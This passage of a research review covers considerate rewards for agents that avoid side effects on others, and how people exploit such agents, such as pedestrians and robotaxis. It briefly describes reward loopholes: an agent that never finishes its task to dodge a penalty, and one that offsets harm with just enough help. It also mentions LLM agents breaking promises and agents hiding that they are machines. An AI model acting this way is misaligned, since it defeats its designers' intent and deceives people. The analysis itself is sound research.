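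Finally, a goal is either reachable or not, so it does not matter if the robot makes it much harder to reach. Talukder, Phillips and Stein (2026), in *Courteous Anticipation*, count the extra work instead. Their planner adds the expected cost of every robot's next task to the cost of the current plan:

$$V(\pi)+\sum_{r\in R}\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim P_r}\big[V_{\tau}(s_\pi)\big]$$

Here $V(\pi)$ is the cost of the plan, $s_\pi$ is the state it leaves behind, and $V_\tau(s_\pi)$ is the cost of doing task $\tau$ from that state. $P_r$ gives the probability of each task that robot $r$ might receive. A neural network for each robot estimates that robot's expected cost, so there is no need to solve every possible task.

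In a simulated restaurant with three robots, this reduced the total cost of a long series of tasks by 20.5% compared with planning for one task at a time. Much of the saving came from each robot planning ahead for its own tasks. Compared with robots that planned ahead only for their own next tasks, the reduction was 6.7%. In a home with two robots of similar abilities, the reductions against the same two baselines were 10.4% and 4.5%.

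#### The model is correct

A planner can avoid a side effect only if its model includes a fact representing that effect. Without a fact for oil on a cell, the truck's direct route would seem harmless. People who write planning models by hand usually include only what the task requires, and they often write the goal at the same time, so the model is suited to that goal.

In *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, Klassen and colleagues argue that models learned from data could make incomplete goals more common. Someone who did not build the model may not know which facts it contains, or may expect the system to fill in the gaps with common sense. But a learned model may also contain facts that its users never thought to mention, which would let a planner notice a side effect they had overlooked.

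#### The designer has listed the possible goals

Klassen and colleagues wrote the lists for their experiments by hand. They suggest that a system could learn such lists from data because many goals recur. For instance, visitors to a library often want to borrow a book.

A goal missing from the list has no protection, and the robot may do more damage to it to save a listed one. For example, a truck that takes a detour to protect the beaver could spill oil across the path of a deer that nobody considered. Adding more goals reduces this risk, but the planner then has to search for a way to reach each one.

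The list could also help someone who wants to do harm. Klassen and colleagues warn that the same techniques could produce plans that deliberately restrict what others can do. For example, if a planner has information about which routes the animals need, someone could use it to block those routes.

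## Rewards that count the welfare of others, 2021 to 2025

In *Be Considerate*, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues added other people's value functions to the acting agent's reward. These people can differ from the agent in their abilities and goals. A value function reflects how much effort each goal takes as well as whether it is reachable.

### The considerate reward

The acting agent works alone until it reaches a *terminal state*, in which its task is over. Others then start from whatever it has left behind. Let $r_1(s,a,s')$ be the agent's own reward when action $a$ takes it from state $s$ to state $s'$. The *considerate reward* adds a term for others at the end:

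$$r_{\text{value}}(s,a,s')=\begin{cases}\alpha_1\, r_1(s,a,s') & \text{if } s' \text{ is not terminal}\\ \alpha_1\, r_1(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\alpha_2\,F(\mathcal{V},P,s') & \text{if } s' \text{ is terminal}\end{cases}$$

$\mathcal{V}$ is a list of value functions that others might have, $P$ gives the probability of each, and $F$ combines their values in the final state into one number. The *caring coefficients* $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ weight the agent's own task and other people's welfare, respectively. If either coefficient is 0, the agent ignores the corresponding term.

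The designer doesn't need to know how many people will come, because two value functions on the list may represent two students or one student who might cook either of two meals.

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues proposed three versions of $F$:

- The *expected value*, $\sum_{V}P(V)\,V(s')$, is the average over the list.
- The *worst case*, $\min_{V}V(s')$, is the lowest value on the list, however unlikely it is.
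- The *capped value*, $\sum_{V}P(V)\min\{V(s'),V(s_0)\}$, counts each value only up to its level in the initial state $s_0$. Harm lowers the agent's reward, but help does not raise it.

Suppose each action deducts one point, there is no discounting and both coefficients are 1. The next student is equally likely to bake, which takes six actions, or to make soup, which takes four. Before leaving, the robot can use one action to wheel a trolley of utensils to the oven, which saves the baker four actions but adds one for the soup cook. Or it can turn on the oven, which saves the baker two. The totals include the robot's extra action.

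| Robot's last step | Baker's value | Soup cook's value | Total, expected value | Total, worst case | Total, capped value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave at once | −6 | −4 | −5 | −6 | −5 |
| Move the trolley | −2 | −5 | −4.5 | −6 | −6.5 |
| Turn on the oven | −4 | −4 | −5 | −5 | −6 |

The robot moves the trolley if it maximises the expected value, turns on the oven if it considers the worst case, and leaves at once if the values are capped.

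Using the worst case may suit a designer who wants to prevent rare disasters, but it lets one very unlikely person determine what the agent does. The capped version comes closest to only avoiding harm, but as Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues noted, the agent can still cause a side effect and do just enough good to make up for it. For example, the robot could use up a student's milk and wash the pan she needs, leaving her value unchanged.

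### Separate coefficients and skills

The list of value functions doesn't distinguish between people. To treat them differently, the designer can give each agent $i$ its own caring coefficient $\alpha_i$. In a terminal state, the reward is then

$$\alpha_1\,r_1(s,a,s')+\gamma\sum_i\alpha_i\sum_j P(V_{ij})\,V^{(i)}_j(s')$$

where $V^{(i)}_j$ is one of the value functions that agent $i$ might have and $P(V_{ij})$ is its probability.

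A designer concerned with fairness could replace the sum over agents with the lowest $\alpha_i$-weighted value, so that the agent looks after whoever is worst off. The designer must then choose the coefficients carefully, because their effect depends on whether the values are positive or negative. If two people's values are −4 and −6, doubling the first person's coefficient gives −8 and shifts the agent's attention to them, as intended. If the values are 4 and 6, the same change gives 8 and shifts the agent's attention to the other person, whose value is now the lowest.

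Two years later, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024) returned to these coefficients in *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI*. They presented the considerate reward as a way to fit an AI agent's behaviour to people with diverse values. In their view, such an agent should pursue its own goals in a way that contributes to the welfare of the whole group and keeps others able to pursue theirs. In the kitchen, this might mean leaving some milk if someone is likely to need it. The agent doesn't have to conform to everyone's preferences or to social norms.

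They let a coefficient apply to a subgroup as well as a person, and suggested two more ways to combine values. One gives larger coefficients to people with lower expected returns. The other uses a voting method to find a collective value function for each subgroup. They reported no new experiments and left open how to set the coefficients, which later work takes up.

The last variant counts skills instead of welfare. In reinforcement learning, an *option* is a skill with its own policy, a set of states in which an agent can start it, and a rule for when it ends. The acting agent's reward in a terminal state becomes

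$$\alpha_1\,r_1(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\alpha_2\sum_{I}P(I)\cdot\mathbb{1}[s'\in I]$$

where $I$ is the set of starting states of a skill that someone may try to use next. The sum is the probability that they can start it. With $\alpha_1$ and $\gamma$ at 1, $\alpha_2$ is a budget: the agent will give up at most that many points to keep a skill available.

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also suggested multiplying each skill's indicator, which is 1 if someone can start the skill and 0 if nobody can, by the value of using the skill. This works only if the values are positive. If each step subtracts a point, a skill that someone can start lowers the agent's reward, so the agent would do better to block that skill.

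### The experiments

All the experiments took place in small gridworlds with deterministic transitions and no discounting. The acting agents used Q-learning.

#### Four kitchens

Three agents attempted the kitchen tasks. The first considered only its own task. The second also considered how well it could do the next student's task itself, as in the future-task reward from 2020. The third used the expected value of the next student's own value function, with both caring coefficients at 1. The table shows the extra steps the robot took, then the extra steps the student needed. A negative number means the student saved steps.

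| What the robot considers | Salad | Peanut | Salt | Cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only its own task | 0, impossible | 0, impossible | 0, impossible | 0, 0 |
| Its own future abilities | 1, 0 | 1, impossible | 1, 1 | 1, −2 |
| The next student's value function | 1, 0 | 2, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, −2 |

In the salad and cookie kitchens, the second and third robots did equally well. In the other two kitchens, only the third robot took the next student's allergy or height into account.

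A robot using the capped value would have had no reason to preheat the oven for the cookies, because the cap removes any reward for making the student better off than at the start.

#### One key for two agents

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues then varied $\alpha_2$ in Craft-World, a grid inspired by the video game Minecraft. Two agents have to make a box from wood, one after the other. Each needs a hammer and the only key to the factory. The second agent can find the key only if the first leaves it in one of two places. Agents lose a point for each step they take.

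When $\alpha_2$ was 0, the first agent left with the key, and the second could not make its box. As soon as $\alpha_2$ rose above 0, the first agent returned the key on its way out, which reduced its own reward only a little and helped the second agent a great deal. At higher values, it also carried extra materials to the factory for the second agent and left the key near the door where the second agent would enter, but the average reward of the two was falling by then. The first agent lost 12 points for leaving extra wood, in addition to the points it lost for its steps, and the second agent could have fetched the wood itself for the same loss or less.

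The decline follows from the formula. With one successor whose value function is known, no discounting and both coefficients at 1, the considerate reward adds up to the combined reward of the two agents, so an agent that maximises it achieves the highest possible total. When $\alpha_2$ is above 1, the first agent will give up more than one point to save the second agent one. If the first agent loses 12 points by delivering the wood and saves the second agent 8, it will deliver the wood whenever $\alpha_2$ is above 1.5, and the pair will lose 4 points overall.

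#### A doll, a garden and a mail room

Another experiment compared the three versions of $F$. Six agents enter a grid one at a time, each from its own entrance, to play with a doll. Each step costs a point, and the acting agent, which plays first, decides where to leave the doll. With $\alpha_1$ at 1 and $\alpha_2$ at 10, the result depended on the reward:

- With the expected value, it left the doll as close as possible to the majority of the agents.
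- With the worst case, it kept the distance to the farthest agent as short as possible.
- With the capped value, it left the doll where it had found it, because any move would have hurt the sixth agent.
- When it considered only its own future abilities, it left the doll at its own entrance.
- With no term for the future, it took the doll away.

In the garden experiment, the acting agent used a separate coefficient for each agent's reward. Three agents wanted to reach an exit, and the shortest path crossed the second agent's garden. The second agent lost 20 points whenever someone walked through it. The acting agent set the coefficients for its own reward and the third agent's to 1. When the second agent's coefficient was 0, the acting agent walked through the garden, and when it was 1, the acting agent went around. When it was 10, the acting agent gave up 50 points to build a fence, which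 forced the third agent to take the longer path too.

If the third agent would otherwise have crossed the garden once, the acting agent lost 50 points on the fence to save the gardener 20. The gardener's coefficient has to be slightly above 2.5 for the fence to be worthwhile to the acting agent, because the fence also makes the third agent take a detour. Without the fence, the three agents together would have had at least 30 more points.

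In the mail-room experiment, five other agents might need a key to collect a package, and some of them cannot enter every room. The acting agent's reward counted how many of them could still reach the key:

| $\alpha_2$ | Where the acting agent leaves the key | Agents who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Room 1, the nearest place | 40% |
| 5 | Room 2 | 80% |
| 25 | The common area, far away | 100% |

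One of the five agents can enter only the common area. The reward averages over all five, so including this agent adds only a fifth of $\alpha_2$. When $\alpha_2$ is 5, that is one point, which is less than the points lost by taking the longer walk.

These results show that the formulas work as intended when the agent knows exactly what others value. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues designed each grid to show a particular effect, so the results are weak evidence of how often the considerate reward would prevent harm elsewhere.

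### The future-task reward as a special case

*Avoiding Side Effects by Considering Future Tasks* had proposed a reward for the acting agent's ability to do other tasks later. Each future task $i$ has a probability $p_i$ and requires the agent to reach a goal state. Its value is $V^*_i(s)=\mathbb{E}[\gamma^{N_i(s)}]$, where $N_i(s)$ is the number of steps the agent would need. The reward, before any comparison with a baseline, is

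$$r_K(s,a,s')=r_1(s,a,s')+\beta\,D(s')\sum_i p_i\,V^*_i(s'),\qquad D(s')=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s' \text{ is terminal}\\ 1-\gamma & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ is the chance that the current task ends at any given step and a new one begins. With no discounting, $\gamma$ is 1 and the factor is 0, so the agent receives the extra reward only in a terminal state. If every value function on the list is the agent's own, this is the considerate reward with $\alpha_1=1$ and $\alpha_2=\beta$, using the expected value. The considerate reward is more general because the list can include people whose abilities differ from the agent's and who may act less than optimally.

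The match is limited because the future-task reward was defined only for $\gamma$ below 1. When $\gamma = 1$, $\gamma^{N_i}$ is also 1 for every goal the agent can reach, so a goal 100 steps away counts as much as one next to it. A designer who wants distance to matter can keep a discount inside the value functions and still give the extra reward only at the end, since the considerate reward works with any value functions.

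The capped version corresponds to a future-task reward with an initial-state baseline, so it can give the agent the same reason to interfere with people as the early penalties did. The 2020 method used an inaction baseline instead. In the sushi restaurant, an agent that computed the 2020 reward exactly never took the customer's dish away with this baseline, but always did without a baseline. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues left other baselines to future work.

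### The incentive never to finish

The agent receives the term for others only when it finishes, so it can avoid a negative term by never finishing. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9, each action has a reward of −1, and five students, each with a caring coefficient of 1, will use the kitchen after the robot. Each student needs three actions to cook, which gives a value of −2.71 per student and −13.55 for all five. If the robot finishes with its next action, it gets −1 − 0.9 × 13.55, or about −13.2. If it keeps acting forever, it gets −10. The robot therefore never finishes, although it has harmed nobody, and the students never get to cook.

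Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues proved that this cannot happen if there is no discounting, every step gives the agent a negative reward, and some policy is certain to finish from every state. Under these conditions, every optimal policy finishes with probability 1. A policy that might run forever from some state has an expected return of minus infinity there, because the negative rewards never stop adding up. A policy that is certain to finish has a finite return, so it is better.

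Their proposition is about the expected value, but the same argument covers the worst case and the capped value, which are also finite. The argument doesn't cover agents that discount the future, as most reinforcement learners do, or agents that earn points along the way. The future-task reward avoids the problem differently, since its values lie between 0 and 1 and finishing never brings a penalty.

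### Where the value functions come from

In the experiments, the researchers trained the other agents first and gave the resulting value functions to the acting agent. They suggested that in practice a designer might obtain these functions by watching the environment, simulating it or asking many people. They did not develop a method for this, and warned that an agent with the wrong value functions could do harm while appearing considerate.

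Senadeera, Karimpanal and colleagues (2022), in *Sympathy-based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, inferred the other agent's rewards from its behaviour. Their agent learns to predict the other's actions, treats the predictions as evidence of how valuable each action is to the other, and works backwards to the rewards that would explain those values. It then learns from a mixture of its own reward $R$ and the inferred reward $\hat{R}$, scaled to a similar size:

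$$R_{\text{symp}}=w_t\,R+(1-w_t)\,\hat{R}$$

The weight $w_t$ is high if an action would leave the other much better off than the agent, and low if it would leave the other much worse off. In a version of Pacman where the player can earn points by harming a ghost, the average weight on the player's own reward was 0.27 when the player harmed the ghost and 0.86 when the ghost killed the player. The sympathetic player harmed the ghost less often than a selfish one and won more games, perhaps because staying away from the ghost altogether is easier to learn. Some constant weights worked as well, but others led to fewer wins or more harm.

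Inferred rewards can be wrong or hard to interpret. In one gridworld, the method inferred that the other agent disliked the learning agent collecting its own pellets. When Senadeera and colleagues made the weight more sensitive to differences between the agents, the learning agent completed its task less often. *EMOTE* (2023) estimates another agent's rewards by relating that agent's situation to the learner's own value function, and compares this approach with the sympathy method. In one adversarial game, the sympathy method failed to infer that the other agent disliked being harmed. *Artificial Empathy* (2026) points out that such inference needs data in which someone has already separated the agent's observations and actions from the rest of the scene.

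An agent can instead estimate others' rewards from its own experience of reward. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, had each agent learn which events it found rewarding and apply this to what it saw happen to others. They tested the method in Clean Up, a game where apples stop growing unless agents clean a river, which earns them no reward. All the agents received the same reward for apples, so the estimates could match the others' true rewards.

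Agents that disliked inequality harvested more with these estimates than with the true rewards, and the poorest agent's return more than doubled. The estimates included a forecast of the reward each agent would receive later. Without this forecast, an agent that has just eaten an apple appears much better off than an agent that is cleaning, even though the cleaner will soon have apples too. Mohamed and colleagues then made apples worth twice as much to two of the five agents. Agents using the estimates still shared the returns more evenly than agents with access to the true rewards, but neither group gave more apples to the agents that valued them more.

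### Self-imagination

Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, proposed a method that does not use other people's rewards. Like attainable utility preservation, it measures what an agent could achieve under a set of random rewards (30 in their experiments), but it also measures what the agent could achieve in another person's position. They called the combination *self-imagination* and *theory of mind*, the ability to reason about other minds.

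The agent learns a function $Q_i(s,a)$ for each random reward from its own experience. With $\varnothing$ for doing nothing and $s^{\text{other}}$ for the state seen from the other person's position, the two terms are

$$R_{\text{side}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\big|\min\{0,\;Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\}\big|,\qquad R_{\text{emp}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\big(Q_i(s^{\text{other}},a)-Q_i(s^{\text{other}},\varnothing)\big)$$

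The agent subtracts the side-effect penalty $R_{\text{side}}$, which counts only losses, from its task reward and adds the empathy term $R_{\text{emp}}$, each with its own weight. Freeing a person who is stuck in one place raises the empathy term, whatever that person wants to do next, because they can then go wherever the random rewards are highest instead of collecting only those available in that place.

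Tong and colleagues based their test on the Chinese story of Sima Guang, a boy who smashed a vat to save a child who had fallen into it. On a small grid, the agent earns a point for reaching a goal and loses 0.01 for each step. It can smash vats, which may be empty or have a person trapped inside. The task reward includes no term for the vats or the people. The table shows results from the last 100 rounds of training in four of the six layouts.

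| Layout and measure | Task reward only | With side-effect penalty | With empathy term | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty vat in the way: vats left intact | 3.8% | 99.5% | 0.7% | 99.2% |
| Person in a vat in the way: rescued | 98.7% | 0.3% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Person in a vat to one side: rescued | 0% | 0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Person in a vat near another vat: rescued | 3.5% | 0% | 100% | 99.7% |
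| Person in a vat near another vat: vats left intact | 97.3% | 100% | 56.1% | 51.9% |

The agent with only a task reward rescued people when breaking their vat gave it a shortcut, but it ignored anyone who required a detour. The side-effect penalty made things worse for trapped people because it discouraged the agent from breaking vats. With both terms, the agent broke a vat to save someone and left empty vats alone when nobody needed help. An agent trained with Bussmann and colleagues' empathic Q-learning rescued people close to its path but did poorly when it had to go out of its way, and it did nothing to protect empty vats.

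Combining the penalty with the empathy term helped mainly when nobody was trapped. In the layout with a second vat nearby, the combination left slightly fewer vats intact than the empathy term alone. The method was not very sensitive to the weights, but when both were as low as 1, the agent smashed empty vats to save time.

Tong and colleagues consider it an advantage over *Be Considerate* that their method does not depend on other people's rewards. The drawback is that the agent judges other people's situations by its own abilities, as in empathic Q-learning, and random rewards give it no information about what anyone wants. The agent could learn that being trapped is bad because it could fall into a vat itself and be stuck until the round ended.

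### People who are there at the same time

The assumption that others start only after the acting agent has finished may be roughly true of a household robot that works while everyone is out, but not of one in a busy kitchen. In a 2021 version of their paper, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues proposed a reward for people who are present together. At every step, the agent receives

$$r_{\text{sim}}=\alpha_1\,r_1(s,a,s')+\sum_i\alpha_i\sum_j P(r_{ij})\,r^{(i)}_j(s,a,s')$$

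where $r^{(i)}_j$ is one of the reward functions that agent $i$ might have. The agent now needs to know others' rewards instead of their value functions.

They tested this in Craft-World with two agents working at once and one key between them. If the key was missing, the second agent went to one of the places for it and waited. The acting agent's behaviour changed at two values of its caring coefficient for the second agent:

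| $\alpha_2$ | Acting agent's behaviour | Acting agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 0.011 and 1 | Uses the key first, then returns it | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | Lets the second agent use the key first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

Returning the key takes one point from the acting agent and saves the second agent 90, so a coefficient above 1/90 is enough to make the acting agent return it. Letting the second agent go first takes another 8 points from the acting agent and saves the second agent 8, so raising the coefficient above 1 changes which agent waits but doesn't improve their combined score.

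The second agent followed a fixed policy, as the other agents do in all the experiments in *Be Considerate*. This keeps the problem within standard reinforcement learning, because the acting agent can treat other people as part of an environment that responds in a stable way. But real people learn from how an agent treats them. A student who notices that the robot always closes the fridge and puts the salt back may stop doing these things herself, and one who finds that it always gives way may start taking the key first.

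## When others take advantage of a considerate agent, 2018 to 2026

People on the road can also learn how a considerate agent behaves. If pedestrians know that a car will always stop for them, they have less reason to wait. A reward that treats their policies as fixed cannot account for this change.

### The crossing game

Suppose a pedestrian reaches the kerb as a car approaches. She can wait or step out, and the car can drive on or yield. The table shows invented payoffs, with the pedestrian's first and the car's second.

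| | Car drives on | Car yields |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian waits | −5, 0 | −1, −2 |
| Pedestrian steps out | −100, −20 | 0, −2 |

This is a version of *chicken*, a game in which each side wants the other to give way, but both do worst if neither does. If the car counts only its own points, the game has two stable outcomes. Either she waits and the car drives on, or she steps out and the car yields.

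Now suppose the car also counts the pedestrian's points, weighted by a caring coefficient $\alpha$. If she waits, driving on is worth $-5\alpha$ to the car and yielding is worth $-2-\alpha$, so it yields whenever $\alpha$ is above 0.5. If she steps out, it yields even when $\alpha$ is 0. A car with $\alpha = 1$ therefore always yields. A pedestrian who knows this always steps out, because she loses 1 point by waiting and nothing by stepping out.

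Making the car less considerate does not solve the problem. With $\alpha$ below 0.5, the car drives past people who wait but still stops for anyone in the road. Stepping into the road then saves the pedestrian 5 points instead of 1, so she has more reason to do it.

Human drivers discourage pedestrians from stepping out partly because they are unreliable. If a driver fails to stop with probability $p$, a pedestrian who steps out loses $100p$ points on average. If she expects that a driver who can stop will still drive past her when she waits, she is better off waiting once $p$ is above 5%. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) analyses this situation with game theory. In its model, the pedestrian yields to a human driver but claims the right to cross in front of a self-driving car. Millard-Ball explained in UC Santa Cruz's *Driving change* that she knows the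 car will follow the law and will not be drunk or distracted. Carmakers also have a legal reason to make their cars stop. *The war between autonomous cars and pedestrians*, in Maclean's, reports that Volvo and Google had promised to accept liability for collisions involving their vehicles.

Millard-Ball concluded that pedestrians could act with impunity, which would slow self-driving cars in cities. In a blog post, *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), he imagined Manhattan and San Francisco gridlocked in 2050. His prediction was theoretical, and it depends on pedestrians recognising which cars drive themselves, as The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* points out. Suppose human drivers fail to stop one time in ten, half the cars drive themselves, and a pedestrian can't tell them apart. Her risk is then 5%, so she gains nothing on average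 by stepping out.

### Exaggerated costs

People can also take advantage of an agent by exaggerating how much its actions harm them. Suppose a robot and a student both need the oven. The robot would lose 6 points by waiting and the student would lose 2, and the robot's caring coefficient for her is 1. If she reports her loss honestly, the robot goes first and the two of them lose 2 points in total. If she says she would lose 10, the robot waits and they lose 6.

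In general, an agent that loses $k$ points by giving way will do so if

$$\alpha\,\hat{c}>k$$

where $\hat{c}$ is the cost that the other person reports. Any report above $k/\alpha$ is enough. Halving the coefficient only means that the student has to claim a little over 12 points instead of a little over 6. If reports are free, everyone who wants priority has a reason to claim a large cost, and the agent can no longer tell a person who would lose 2 points from one who would lose 50.

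An agent that makes a large claim may still be honest, because different agents' rewards may be on very different scales. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues noted that caring coefficients could in principle correct for this, but appropriate values may be hard to find. Inferring from behaviour how much an agent is affected does not remove the incentive to exaggerate either, since a student who wants the oven can act impatient.

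### Experiments on exploiting AI partners

In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) tested two explanations for why people cooperate less with machines. People might expect machines to be selfish, or they might take advantage of machines they expect to cooperate. Nearly 2,000 people recruited online each played one of five games for real money, either with an anonymous person or with an AI agent that imitated how people play.

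In the Trust game, the first player can end the game with 30 points each or let the second player decide. The second player can choose 70 points each, or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing. In Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma, the players choose at the same time, and each can gain by defecting (refusing to cooperate) if the other cooperates. In Stag Hunt, defecting against a cooperative partner leaves the partner with nothing but halves the defector's payoff.

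| Game | Participants | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with AI | Expected a human to cooperate | Expected AI to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, second player | 403 in both roles | 75% | 34% | 79% | 83% |
| Chicken | 204 | 69% | 56% | 67% | 70% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 201 | 49% | 36% | 59% | 52% |
| Stag Hunt | 205 | 86% | 80% | 78% | 79% |

People expected about as much cooperation from AI as from humans, which counts against the first explanation. They cooperated significantly less with AI in every game except Stag Hunt, where defecting against a cooperative partner would have earned them fewer points than cooperating. This suggests that they wanted to earn more rather than to beat a machine.

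The fifth game, Reciprocity, had 326 participants. The AI or human partner could do the first player a favour at its own risk, and the first player could then return the favour or keep everything. Of those who received a favour, 43% returned it when the partner was human and 22% when it was an AI agent. People also felt less guilty about exploiting the AI than about exploiting a human.

Exploiting the AI agent may be reasonable, because it had no use for the points. Karpus and colleagues acknowledged that exploiting an AI that cannot feel anything may often be rational. They ran four more experiments with 636 people and told half of them that the AI earned money for an institution. People still exploited it in the Trust game. In Chicken they cooperated more than before, perhaps partly because they were more cautious during the COVID-19 pandemic. None of these experiments shows how people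 would treat an AI agent whose losses fall on a particular person, such as a passenger in a robotaxi.

#### Later experiments

Later results are mixed. *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation* (2024) found no significant difference between how often people cooperated with humans (52%) and with AI agents (49%). But people who defected were more likely to be exploiting a partner they expected to cooperate when that partner was an AI agent. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) found that, in groups whose members saw only anonymous, combined results, cooperation depended on how the group behaved and not on whether partners were labeled as AI. A review, *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), reports that studies have repeatedly found lower cooperation with machines, but concludes that AI does not consistently weaken or strengthen cooperation.

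The effect also varies between countries. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, repeated the Trust game and the Prisoner's Dilemma with 600 people in Japan and compared them with the 604 Americans who played them in the original study.

| | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, second player, Japan | 66% | 56% |
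| Trust, second player, United States | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, Japan | 41% | 42% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, United States | 49% | 36% |

Neither difference in Japan was statistically significant. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting a gap as small as the one it observed, so Japanese players may still exploit AI a little. There is stronger evidence, at least in the Trust game, that they exploit AI less than Americans do. Japanese players who had exploited an AI agent rated their guilt at an average of 2.5 out of 6, compared with 0.7 for Americans. Guilt may explain the difference in behaviour, but the study shows only a correlation.

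### Robotaxis and assertive driving

Carscoops' *PSA* (2026) describes a video from September 2026 in which a man hides behind a pole and jumps into the road in front of a Tesla Cybercab, a robotaxi with no steering wheel or pedals. The car stopped every time he interfered with it, and a driver behind it was stuck until they could change lanes. Herger's *Tesla Cybercab Challenged by Idiot* (2026) reports that Kyle Vogt, the founder of the robotaxi company Cruise, had earlier collected videos of people doing similar things. The videos show that people test these cars, but not how often. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that people are also more likely to deny the right of way to a self-driving car than to another human driver.

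Waymo's cars used to wait whenever they reached a stop sign at the same time as another driver. By 2025 the company was making them "confidently assertive", product manager Chris Ludwick said in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025). He said this was necessary to expand the service in San Francisco, because cars that are too passive disrupt traffic. Bindley compared the cars to a nice guy tired of being taken advantage of, but Ludwick did not say that people had been exploiting them.

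Assertive driving also burdens people who never exploited the cars. One pedestrian told Bindley that a Waymo started accelerating as soon as he had walked past the front of it on a crosswalk. Assertive driving is also a weak defence against people who step out on purpose. In the crossing game, a pedestrian is deterred only if she believes the car is more than 5% likely to hit her, and a company cannot make that threat credible while promising that its cars always stop.

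### Defences and their costs

#### Making consideration conditional

An agent can be considerate only towards people who are considerate in return. In the kitchen, suppose a student gains 8 points by taking the robot's turn with the key. If the robot responds by taking her next two turns, she loses 8 points each time. With probability $p$ of each further meeting, her total gain is

$$8-8p-8p^2$$

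which is negative once $p$ is above about 0.62. This can work among housemates, but not with a pedestrian the car will never meet again. The robot also has to recognise people and judge their reasons correctly, or it may punish someone who had an emergency.

Wang and colleagues provide some evidence that agents do better when they do not always cooperate. In their study, 1,152 students in China played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, exchanging messages with a new partner in each round. Some played with other people and some with agents based on the language model GPT-4. Agents instructed to seek the best joint result always cooperated, but when people knew they were playing with a machine, they cooperated significantly less with these agents than with other people. "Fair" agents, which balanced their own interests with joint ones and slightly favoured their own, received about as much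 cooperation as people did.

The fair agents sometimes broke promises to cooperate, mostly to avoid risk or an unequal result, and a designer who copied them would have to accept that. The experiment does not show that breaking promises caused people to cooperate, and because every partner was new, it did not test whether agents should remember and punish individuals.

#### Limiting what the agent gives up

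A designer can cap how many points an agent will sacrifice for others. If the robot never gives up more than 3 points for one person, the student cannot get it to make the 6-point sacrifice by inflating her claim. But the robot would also refuse to make that sacrifice for someone who really would lose 50 points. If the cap is on the total instead, the first people to make claims can use it up before someone in greater need arrives. In traffic, neither limit can apply to safety, because the car has to stop for the hundredth person who steps out as well as the first.

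#### Protecting only basic options

The agent can ignore convenience and consider only whether people are still able to do something. The version of the considerate reward that counts skills treats each skill as either available or not, so a student gains nothing by exaggerating how much she dislikes waiting. She could still falsely claim that she cannot reach the salt, but the robot can check that more easily than it can check her annoyance. However, the robot also ignores real inconvenience, so it could leave the salt somewhere that takes her ten minutes to reach.

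#### Verifying costs

An agent can measure how long people wait or how far they have to walk instead of asking them. This makes lying harder, but it requires monitoring people, and it favours harms that are easy to measure over pain or distress. A designer could also charge for priority, as Pigou proposed charging polluters. If the designer charges the student 6 points, the amount the robot loses by waiting, she benefits from going first only if her own loss from waiting is above 6. But with real money, the charge would give priority to people who can afford it.

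#### Hiding that the agent is an AI

People may cooperate more if they think an agent is human. Karpus and colleagues discussed this possibility in 2021 but warned that people who are never sure whether they are dealing with a machine may start to exploit other humans too. Wang and colleagues add that concealing whether an agent is a machine can be deceptive.

### Negative caring coefficients

An agent that punishes people by lowering the caring coefficients it assigns them needs to keep those coefficients at or above zero. If a person's coefficient is negative, the agent benefits from harm to that person. In the crossing game, if the pedestrian steps out, driving on is worth $-20-100\alpha$ to the car, where $\alpha$ is its caring coefficient for her, and yielding is worth −2. Once $\alpha$ falls below −0.18, the car prefers to hit her, even though it loses 20 points in the collision.

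Someone could also deliberately choose a negative coefficient. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues warned that the same method could produce agents that try to reduce other people's welfare or ability to act. The information that lets an agent be considerate, such as who needs the only key, would also help it do the most damage. But negative coefficients can have harmless uses. In their example, an agent gives a negative coefficient to a deer's option of eating the vegetables in a garden, and builds a fence.

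### When exploitation is an acceptable price

Exploitation is not always bad overall. In the crossing game, the pedestrian and the car lose 5 points in total if she waits and it drives on, but only 2 if she steps out and it yields. Millard-Ball suggested that self-driving cars might encourage a shift towards pedestrian-oriented neighbourhoods. People who want such neighbourhoods may see slower cars as a benefit.

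The argument is weaker if people step out when they have little to gain. A pedestrian who steps out to avoid losing 1 point makes the car lose 2. Passengers and the drivers behind also lose time, and a sudden stop can cause an accident. Ophelia Deroy, the senior author of the 2021 experiments, made a similar point about drivers in LMU's *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI*. Refusing to let one self-driving car into traffic is a small act of self-interest, but if everyone refuses, the cars jam the side streets.

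Exploitation can also change how the agents behave. Karpus and colleagues noted in 2021 that machines that learn from their interactions with people may come to predict less cooperation and cooperate less in return. People who had never exploited them would then receive less consideration too.

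## Changes in people's beliefs and preferences, 2022 to 2026

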